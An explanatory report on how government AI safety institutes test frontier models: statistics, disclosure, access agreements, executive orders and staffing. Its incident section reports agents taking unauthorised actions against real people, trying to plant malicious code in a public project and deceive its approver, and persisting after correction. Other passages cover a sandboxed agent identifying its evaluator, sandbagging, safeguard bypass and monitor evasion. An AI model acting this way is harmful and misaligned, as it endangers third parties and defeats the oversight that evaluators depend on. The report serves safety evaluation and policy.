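Failure on every attempt is much less informative. If a model failed all ten attempts, the Wilson interval for its success rate would still run from zero to 28%. A minister who read "the model could not complete the attack" might wrongly conclude that it never would.

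More attempts would make the estimate more precise, but they cost money. A hundred attempts with 30 successes would narrow the interval to between 22% and 40%, but could use ten billion tokens at 100 million each. AISI has released a tool that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

Testers cannot learn how a model would do against a real bank by repeating attempts on one imitation network. "The Last Ones" has no security staff to stop the attack, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

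Sceptics went further, arguing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Test results partly support the comparison, since GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's public models have safeguards that AISI's testers remove or get round, and a successful attack may take months to come to light. But the sceptics are right that a high score in a simulation does not by itself predict real-world damage.

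### Reporting to the developer and the public

The developer needs the results early enough to act on them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes how AISI's red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot after working on its safeguards for about six hours. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

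AISI does not want to tell developers everything about its tests. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its next model to answer them, even unintentionally, and the test would lose its value. But a developer that receives only a score may doubt it and won't know what to fix. In 2024 AISI was still working out how much to share, and how to tell a developer about a finding that affected national security.

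The public gets even less information, and the amount depends on the government. AISI published its Mythos Preview results six days after Anthropic announced the model. The post gave the scores, the number of attempts and the token limits, which was enough for outsiders to calculate the intervals above.

CAISI also published assessments until June 2026, when Trump administration officials told it to stop while they implemented the president's new order on AI and security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its staff continued to test models for the government.

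Partners still published some of the centre's work. In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Scale released DualChem in October. But in the autumn *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, still described the centre's own publications as halted. Secrecy may be sensible for details that would help an attacker, but it also means that nobody outside the government can check the quality of the testing.

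### Measuring how far one model is behind another

"The Last Ones" measures whether a model can do a specific dangerous task. An institute can also measure how far a model is behind its rivals. CAISI and AISI have both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anybody can download.

AISI compared the cyber abilities of leading open models with those of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It found that two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

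Knowing how many months open models trail closed ones is more useful to a minister than a percentage score. A developer can restrict a closed model to trusted customers, but can't take back an open one after people have downloaded it. If a closed model first showed a dangerous ability in January, AISI's figures suggest an open model might match it between May and August. The government would have until then to prepare banks and hospitals.

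The published gap applies only to cyber security, and the gap in biology or ordinary office work could be quite different. It is also based on release dates, although a company may have had its model for months before releasing it. The real gap between the laboratories could therefore be longer.

AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes how fast the best models appear to improve. If the newest closed models make better use of a large computing budget than open models do, a test with a small budget will make the gap between them look shorter than it is.

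CAISI has a duty to advance American interests, so readers have some reason to be wary when its comparisons favor American companies. AISI's tests of the same models are therefore a useful check. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the two institutes agreed that the model trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

### Where testing falls short

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a *lower bound*, meaning that the model can do at least what the tests show, and possibly more.

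In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a test that involves attacking industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial part. A month later, the newer version completed the whole attack.

A model may also recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform, after taking some precautions to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

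A model that recognises a test might follow instructions more carefully than usual, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI has examined ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Test recognition is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that refuses a harmful request in a test might still comply in real use, whereas a model that completes a simulated 32-step attack has shown that it can do so, even if it recognised the simulation.

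Good tasks also stop being useful as models improve. In chemistry and biology, models first matched AISI's human experts on open-ended questions in 2024, and by the end of 2025 they were beating the experts by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. When every new model beats the experts, the test no longer helps anyone decide which model is more dangerous. This happens sooner if models can memorise the answers, so Scale kept DualChem's data private, as NIST does with AITE's.

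AISI's simulated networks did not stay difficult for long. The institute published results for seven models on its two networks in early 2026, and by mid-May one model had finished both. AISI has said it will build networks with active defences. These will be harder and more realistic, but they will take more work to build and may become too easy for future models just as quickly.

### When a test reached real people

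On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains that some AI agents had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations.

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, though it admitted that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

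Mythos 5 went outside the task in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The runs were not independent, because some agents used what an earlier one had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to a single connected effort. A confidence interval would therefore not be valid for these figures as it would be for results from "The Last Ones".

The agents did not break out of their sandbox to reach the internet, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and had not told the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve by the intended route, but agents also went too far in runs where the instructions were correct.

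AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It also had no system for monitoring the test as it happened. Its general security monitoring triggered an alert only after an agent had begun to act.

The incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise the power of the developers' products, since AISI, a government institute, ran the test and its account is embarrassing to the institute itself. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected such a stunt. Other testers had similar trouble. OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error gave one of its models internet access during a test involving the security firm Irregular, and the model exploited a real website, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and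 organisations during cyber tests* (2026).

AISI ended the runs and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert. It also stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made three changes:

- Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and the institute controls more closely what agents can reach.
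- New monitoring follows an evaluation while it is running and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers have to assume that an agent may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a solution.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that the changes were in place and that it could resume most of its evaluation work. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes. AISI called this the first phase, with more work to come.

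The new controls restrict an agent's internet access, so it may do worse in a test than it would for a real attacker, who can use the whole internet. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic, but it now has to accept some risk of underestimating a model in order to protect people outside the laboratory. A full simulation may be enough for some questions. In late September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, attempted unauthorised attacks of a similar kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did, and all the attacks in that test took place in simulations.

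On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Anthropic restarted the model from a point in the record of the original run. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The test conditions alone therefore cannot explain the attack.

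AISI also ran replays in which it edited the model's summary of its own progress to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often. Its written reasoning tended to conclude, wrongly, that the target was simulated, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Sometimes it acknowledged that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave too well, but Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test and behaved badly, even after AISI had corrected the mistake. This is a strong argument for limiting what an agent can reach rather than relying on it to recognise where the test ends.

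## How do institutes get access to models?

Most institutes test unreleased models because the developers let them. AISI and CAISI have signed voluntary agreements with the largest American companies but cannot force a company to sign. The European Commission can demand access under the AI Act and fine a company that refuses. An institute can test a chatbot that is already on sale without permission, so agreements and laws matter mostly for *pre-deployment access* (access before a model's public release) and for kinds of access that ordinary customers never get.

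### What each level of access can show

| Access | What a tester can do | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask anything a customer could ask | How the product behaves with its safeguards on |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Measure dangerous abilities without refusals getting in the way | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Visible reasoning | Read the model's working as well as its answer | Whether it noticed the test, cheated or planned to deceive |
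| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on relevant tasks | How much ability ordinary prompts fail to bring out |
| Weights | Run, alter and look inside a separate copy | What a thief could do with the model, and sometimes why it behaves as it does |
| Internal documents | Check training data, the developer's own tests and its security plans | Whether the developer's safety claims match its evidence |

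A tester can separate a model's abilities from the effect of its safeguards by comparing versions with and without them. If the unrestricted version completes 40 hacking tasks and the public version completes five, the safeguards are preventing most of the hacking the model could otherwise do, and the developer has to keep them from failing. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

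Many developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none. The full text can be very revealing. For example, AISI learned from it that Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of a simulation. But a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence of innocent behaviour.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone who holds them can usually train away the model's refusals. For a closed model, this matters only if somebody steals the weights, which may be a realistic risk. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving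 is right, a test of the public version greatly understates the danger. But giving the weights to an institute creates another copy to steal, so a developer can reasonably keep them on its own computers and let testers connect from outside.

Evaluators can use a developer's internal documents to answer questions that they can't settle by prompting the model. For example, the surest way to find out whether a model memorised a test is to search its training data.

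The length of access also matters. A team that has a model's weights for three days may learn less than a team that has ordinary API access for a month.

### The voluntary agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The briefing also notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

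Coverage has since improved. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Under the agreements CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. It can also test in classified environments, which should allow officials to use secret material in a test without showing it to the company. NIST expects the results to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention any right to delay a launch in its announcement.

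According to the same announcement, CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations" by May, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The total may also include assessments after release and other research, since the preceding sentence in the announcement covers these as well as tests before release. NIST does not say how many different models were evaluated, and testing one model for hacking, chemistry and biology might count as one evaluation or three. The figure is good evidence that CAISI has regular access to models, but it gives little indication of how often that access comes before release.

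AISI's agreements are also voluntary and provide for testing before release, but they do not guarantee that AISI sees every model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that its relationships allow it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Focusing on such models is a sensible use of limited staff, but a company could decide that its newest model is too small a jump to share.

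Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreements with both institutes. With CAISI, Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. With AISI, it will study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots respond to users in sensitive situations. Much of this is joint research rather than inspection, and companies also get help from government specialists in weapons and cyber attacks. Nonprofit evaluators also have to negotiate for access, but without a government's backing.

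### Executive Order 14409

The presidential order of 2 June 2026 on AI and security, Executive Order 14409, added another voluntary route, this time centred on hacking. It lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", the label for models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
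- work with the government to choose those partners, which might be companies that run power grids or banks.

Officials have to protect the company's secrets in return, including against leaks by insiders.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary, reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and calls the shorter period an improvement because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. By AISI's 2024 estimates, a month is enough for automated tests and a round of expert testing, but hardly enough for a study with human volunteers. The period could also be much shorter, since 30 days is the maximum.

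The order gave officials until 1 August to design a framework for this, and they finished on time. The framework covers tests of whether models can carry out cyber attacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August the White House went through it with the companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement, but the administration had no plans to publish it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details.

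The order does not require this much secrecy. It classifies the hacking tests and the threshold but not the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Keeping the tests secret makes sense, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts or how a hospital applies to become a trusted partner.

The White House had still not released the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Democrats in Congress had pressed for answers a week earlier (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework is separate from the accord that six companies signed in September. The deadlines for carrying out that accord, 31 December 2026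 and 31 January 2027, concern company boards, internal controls and external auditors, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Critics also object to the order's design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do secret work for the military, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes look compatible with keeping the tests classified, but they would take some time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

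### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

Although the order disclaims compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after President Trump signed it, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, saying publicly that the government had requested this. The administration approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank regularly opposes the administration, and Adam Conner wrote both this article and the list of open questions, so the two pieces are not independent criticism.

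His case is still a good one. OpenAI's statement is direct evidence that a government request changed a launch. There is no similarly direct evidence that the company complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, although its managers almost certainly knew about it. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, also describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration.

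Conner accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the lack of published rules, court review and a role for Congress. A company that receives a "request" from officials who have just restricted its competitor's product cannot easily refuse, and it has no formal decision to challenge in court.

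### The dispute over British access

The American government's influence over developers also affected Britain's access to models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only and did not give it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had no part in the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which followed up a Financial Times report.

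Named sources have confirmed part of this account. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to widen access. De Zoete acknowledged the gap in his letter to the committee, and AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. AISI had therefore lost its special treatment, but Anthropic had not singled it out. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before.

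The reason for the gap is less certain. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's unnamed sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, on the Greek news site enikos.gr. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

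Sources in both governments reported the request, so it very probably happened, but its scope is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, but British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear whether the request came before Anthropic's decision about that model. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have complied so far.

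The American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of Astra fits that policy if American officials had finished with the model first. The reasoning is understandable, because a model that finds software flaws would help any government that wants to break into software. But the UK is a close ally with one of the most experienced testing teams in the world. If AISI has to wait until after a launch, the developer doesn't get a second opinion while it can still change the product.

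On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. Butcher, who relays the report, calls the original request an order and a "ban", which is stronger than Politico's wording. Narayan was more careful the next day. The Indian Express reported that he confirmed AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", but the announcement did not list the other models. Gemini is Google's, and Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the one model he named is little evidence of how the dispute ended. It is also unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

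Narayan did not present the result as permanent, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The European Union's power to demand access

The EU does not have to rely on agreements. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use Article 92 of the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, acting through the EU AI Office. The Act sets out a path from a first question to a fine:

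1. The Commission asks the developer for documents or other information. It has to give its reasons and a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may hold informal talks with the developer first.
2. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then open an evaluation. It needs one of two grounds. Either the information from the developer is not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk from one of the most capable models. A warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts can prompt such an investigation.
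3. The Commission requests access to the model, again with reasons and a deadline. It can ask for a connection through an interface for software or for "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may appoint independent experts to do the testing.
4. If the evaluation reveals a problem, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce the risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
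5. The Commission can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. It first has to send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Refusing access at the third step is an offence in itself, so a company can be fined for it before the process ends, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Without this rule, a company with a dangerous model would be better off keeping the testers out and arguing about the evidence later.

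The phrase "further appropriate technical means" could cover most of the access in the table above. But Article 92 does not mention weights, fine-tuning or versions without safeguards, and a developer could argue that a particular request goes further than is necessary for the evaluation. AISI and CAISI avoid this dispute because the company has already agreed to cooperate. The Commission may have to win such a dispute, possibly in court, before testing starts.

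The path also works poorly for testing just before a launch. Each request needs reasons and a deadline, while an institute with a standing agreement can receive a model within days of its completion. The Act's duties also apply to developers that put models on the EU market. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so the Commission probably had no more right to it than AISI did.

### Voluntary or compulsory access?

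Supporters of compulsory access can cite the events of September as evidence that an institute that depends on goodwill can lose access to a model overnight, without a hearing or an explanation. The Congressional Research Service also warns that voluntary schemes leave gaps in coverage when a major developer declines to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short. A company that expects an embarrassing result has the most reason to stay out, so the gaps are likely to appear where testing matters most.

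But a British law would probably not have secured Mythos 5.1. Parliament could require developers to submit a model to AISI before selling it in the UK, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. If the US government had formally blocked the model's export, the company would have faced conflicting legal duties and would most likely have obeyed its own government. No British or EU law can remove that problem while the leading developers are American. However, a jurisdiction with a large market can make it expensive for developers to withhold a model, and the EU's market is much larger than Britain's.

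Voluntary access has produced better testing so far. Companies have given AISI and CAISI unreleased models with their safeguards switched off, and they would probably share less with a body that could fine them. The EU's power is too new for a fair comparison.

A law can also protect developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to explain its request and hear the company, and a court can overturn any fine. The American framework is formally voluntary, but its rules are secret and companies have reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The compulsory European procedure is arguably safer for a developer in a dispute with the government.

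A workable compromise would keep the agreements for everyday testing and add a narrow legal duty for the few most capable models. Developers would have to give access to these models before release, for a fixed period, under published rules and with a right of appeal. Proposals in Congress, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would already make evaluation before deployment compulsory. Only the US could enforce such a duty on American developers wherever they sell their models. The duty would help AISI only if American law also allowed allies to take part in the tests.

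## Which skills does an institute need?

An institute needs technical staff to test models and policy staff to make the results useful to ministers. AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. Two people lead the institute as equals. The chief research officer runs the science, and the director runs policy, national security and operations.

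### Building and running the test

Machine-learning researchers do most of the elicitation, and some models need a lot of work before anyone can test them. CAISI evaluates biological AI models, such as tools for designing molecules, which can't be tested with written questions alone. The evaluator has to adapt the model, choose suitable tasks and find reliable data to check its answers against. CAISI wants applicants for this job to have done research with such models, and doesn't accept a degree as a substitute. For the senior grade, its example is someone who has created a widely used benchmark or model.

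Engineers make it possible to run a test many times. Ten attempts to attack a simulated network require ten clean copies of the network and a full record of what the model did in each. AISI therefore wants its cyber evaluation team to combine cyber security and machine-learning researchers with research and infrastructure engineers (AISI, *Cyber Security researcher*).

Jobs at CAISI can be broader. It expects one "member of technical staff" to invent evaluations, build infrastructure, write briefings and track foreign competition. This may be partly because its budget is small. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

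Security staff protect the institute's secrets and protect outsiders from its tests. AISI advertised for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* to work out how new evaluations could go wrong, write alerts suited to model tests and rehearse the response. Applicants had to be good software engineers who "think adversarially", but they did not need a career in security. On 28 July 2026, nine days after applications closed, AISI noticed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people.

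### Knowing the danger and measuring it

Engineers can run a test correctly without knowing whether it measures anything important, so cyber specialists decide what a realistic attack looks like and how significant a model's success is. AISI's example of such a specialist is a penetration tester (someone organisations pay to break into their systems) with at least a year's experience and strong programming skills.

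CAISI wants similar experience, but its cyber specialists must already hold a clearance for top-secret intelligence because they need access to classified material immediately. AISI sponsors new staff through the clearance process. CAISI's requirement lets specialists start useful work sooner, but it excludes most people who have never worked for the government or its contractors.

Biologists and chemists can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. No single specialist can do this for every threat. For example, an expert on viruses may miss an error in a recipe for a nerve agent. One of the biologists CAISI is hiring will therefore also build a network of scientists and security officials to help decide which abilities to measure.

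Social scientists study what people do with AI and make sure that the groups of volunteers they compare have similar skills. AISI's *Blog* describes the institute's large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science* in December 2025, and a pilot study of how much AI helps with common work tasks. CAISI also plans productivity studies, and field tests in which people compare AI systems during their ordinary work.

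Statisticians work out how strong a conclusion the results support. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of ten hacking tasks and succeeds 60 times out of 100. If all the attempts were independent, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 50% to 69%. But the model may have solved the same six tasks every time and failed the other four every time. The repeats would then add almost no information about how it would do on other tasks of the same kind, and the interval for those tasks would be 31% to 83%. AISI has released HiBayES, a statistical tool that accounts for such groupings.

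The people who run evaluations need statistical skills themselves, rather than relying on one specialist who sees the data at the end. CAISI's evaluator of biological models, for example, has to calculate the uncertainty in the results as well as run the tests.

### Turning a minister's question into a test

A health minister might ask, "Could AI shut down our hospitals?" Policy and technical staff have to break this into smaller questions. Can a model take over a network like a hospital's once it is inside? How many real hospitals have networks as weak as the one tested? Can criminals get hold of the model? The institute can test the first, but it needs help from the health service and the national cyber agency to answer the others.

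At AISI, technical programme managers do part of this work. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (AISI, August 2026) calls for someone who can turn "we should probably look into X" into a workable plan. The manager need not be a machine-learning researcher, but must understand the research well enough to challenge it and to recommend stopping failing projects.

AISI is also building a team to write risk models of how people could lose control of AI agents, according to its *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*. The team will set out what would have to happen in each scenario, then tell testers which experiments would best show whether the scenario is plausible. For example, if a scenario requires a model to evade its monitors and copy itself to another computer, and testers already know it can copy itself, they should focus on whether it can evade the monitors.

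The policy staff also advise ministers directly. AISI's strategy team had nine people when the institute advertised for a Strategy Lead who understood how British central government works. Candidates had to write a ministerial briefing of at most two pages about an AI issue and defend their choices at interview. This is a good test of the job, because whoever briefs a minister has to decide which uncertainties the minister needs to know about and which can go in an appendix.

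The strategy team also removes legal obstacles to research, which can prevent even a skilled cyber team from running experiments. It has recently worked on reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to computers a crime, and on reforms to testing for explicit material.

Negotiating with developers takes both technical and political skill. Negotiators must settle which version of a model the institute will receive, for how long, and what it may publish. If they don't understand safeguards, they may accept a version that refuses every question the testers want to ask. AISI expects its director to secure companies' cooperation while keeping the institute independent and retaining the public's trust, aims that conflict when a company dislikes a result.

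Other policy staff write guidance. CAISI wants a computer scientist who can draft technical guidelines, manage successive versions and negotiate with standards organisations. Staff who handle classified material may also have to explain a finding in writing to a hospital without revealing the secret evidence behind it.

An institute also needs people with diplomatic skills. AISI's director decides what the UK wants from cooperation with other governments, and the institute announced agreements with Australia and Germany in May and June 2026. A negotiator from another government may want test results that AISI has promised a developer it will keep secret.

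The EU AI Office needs more lawyers than a research institute does. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes plans to recruit about 40 people during 2027 if the budget allows. They include ten kinds of technical specialist, from AI chip experts to social scientists. Legal officers need a law degree and two or three years' experience in fields such as competition or product safety law, including practical work on investigations or compliance. Paralegals will keep the case files and track deadlines, because a missed deadline could damage a case even when the technical evidence is good.

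### From a test score to advice

CAISI expects its senior cyber specialists to explain to officials why a technical finding matters. AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks is an example of how to do this.

An adviser could turn this into a deadline by recommending that hospitals fix the relevant weaknesses within four months of the release of any closed model that shows a new hacking ability. The adviser would pick the shorter period because fixing the weaknesses late would do more harm than fixing them early, and because the gap has been narrowing. If the briefing reaches the minister six weeks after the release, hospitals have only about two and a half months left.

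The advice rests on two assumptions that are not in the test results. The adviser is using a gap AISI measured in the past as a forecast, and is assuming that models that perform similarly on a set of tasks are equally useful to a criminal. The adviser should state both assumptions, but officials cut them first when they shorten the briefing. By the time the finding reaches a speech, it may have become "open AI is five months behind", with no range and no mention of cyber security.

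Another AISI finding, from October 2026, is even easier to summarize badly. The institute studied open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This filtering was effective, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training. A minister told only that "filtering works" might see no problem with releasing such a model, although anyone who downloaded it could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

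Demonstrations can mislead too. AISI's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* describes a job that includes turning research into slides and demos for ministers. A minister who watched Claude Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network in April would have understood the threat much faster than one who read a table of results, but would not have seen the seven attempts out of ten in which the model failed to finish.

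Politics can also change a finding before it reaches the public. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November 2026 CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a published technical report lets outsiders check what ministers or presidents say about the findings.

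### Borrowed expertise

No institute employs a specialist in every danger. AISI can ask the National Cyber Security Centre about real attackers, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory about chemical and biological weapons. AISI's risk-modelling team also plans to use the national security services' expertise, which universities and companies don't have.

The US has a more formal arrangement, the TRAINS Taskforce, whose name stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. CAISI chairs it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 were:

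- the Pentagon, whose AI office and NSA both took part
- ten national laboratories, along with the Energy Department that oversees them
- Homeland Security, the parent department of the government's cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health, for medical and biological research

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The agencies lend specialists and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments. This collaboration is particularly useful for assessing risks related to nuclear weapons, since CAISI could hardly recreate a national laboratory's knowledge with $10 million a year.

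Borrowed specialists answer to their own agencies, which may need them most urgently at the same time as CAISI does. The NSA and the cybersecurity agency, for example, now share responsibility for the government's classified hacking tests, which could leave them with fewer people to lend. An institute's own staff therefore need to know enough to ask borrowed experts the right questions and understand the answers.

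### An illustration: the team for one cyber evaluation

Suppose an institute has four weeks to find out whether a new model can take over a computer network like a hospital's. It already has a simulated network it can adapt. The staffing figures below are invented for illustration.

| Role | People | Share of their time | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | 1 | Full | Agrees the question and keeps the work on schedule |
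| Cyber specialists | 2 | Full | Design the attack, solve it themselves and judge what the model did |
| Machine-learning researcher | 1 | Full | Gets the model's best performance |
| Infrastructure engineer | 1 | Full | Runs copies of the network and saves the records |
| Security engineer | 1 | Full | Limits the model's access and monitors it during the test |
| Statistician | 1 | Half | Sets the number of attempts and checks the claims |
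| Policy adviser | 1 | Half | Works with the health ministry and writes the briefing |
| Negotiator with legal knowledge | 1 | Half | Agrees access and publication terms with the developer |

The test takes nine people, equivalent to seven and a half working full time, for a total of 30 person-weeks. Combining roles could save several salaries. The machine-learning researcher might also be a good statistician, for example, and the programme manager might write the briefing.

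The institute should be more careful about having the same person handle security and run the test, because an engineer trying to finish before a launch has a reason to ignore an awkward alert. It is also worth having the cyber specialists attempt the task themselves. In AISI's July incident, a mistake in the instructions made some tasks look impossible to solve as intended, and someone who had worked through the instructions might have spotted it.

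### Which tasks can AI do for evaluators?

AI systems already mark written answers, and CAISI uses or plans to use automated attacks alongside human testers. AISI has also used frontier models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes. Candidates for the strategy job, a policy role, could also use AI to write their ministerial briefing, but they had to explain which model they had used and what they had asked it.

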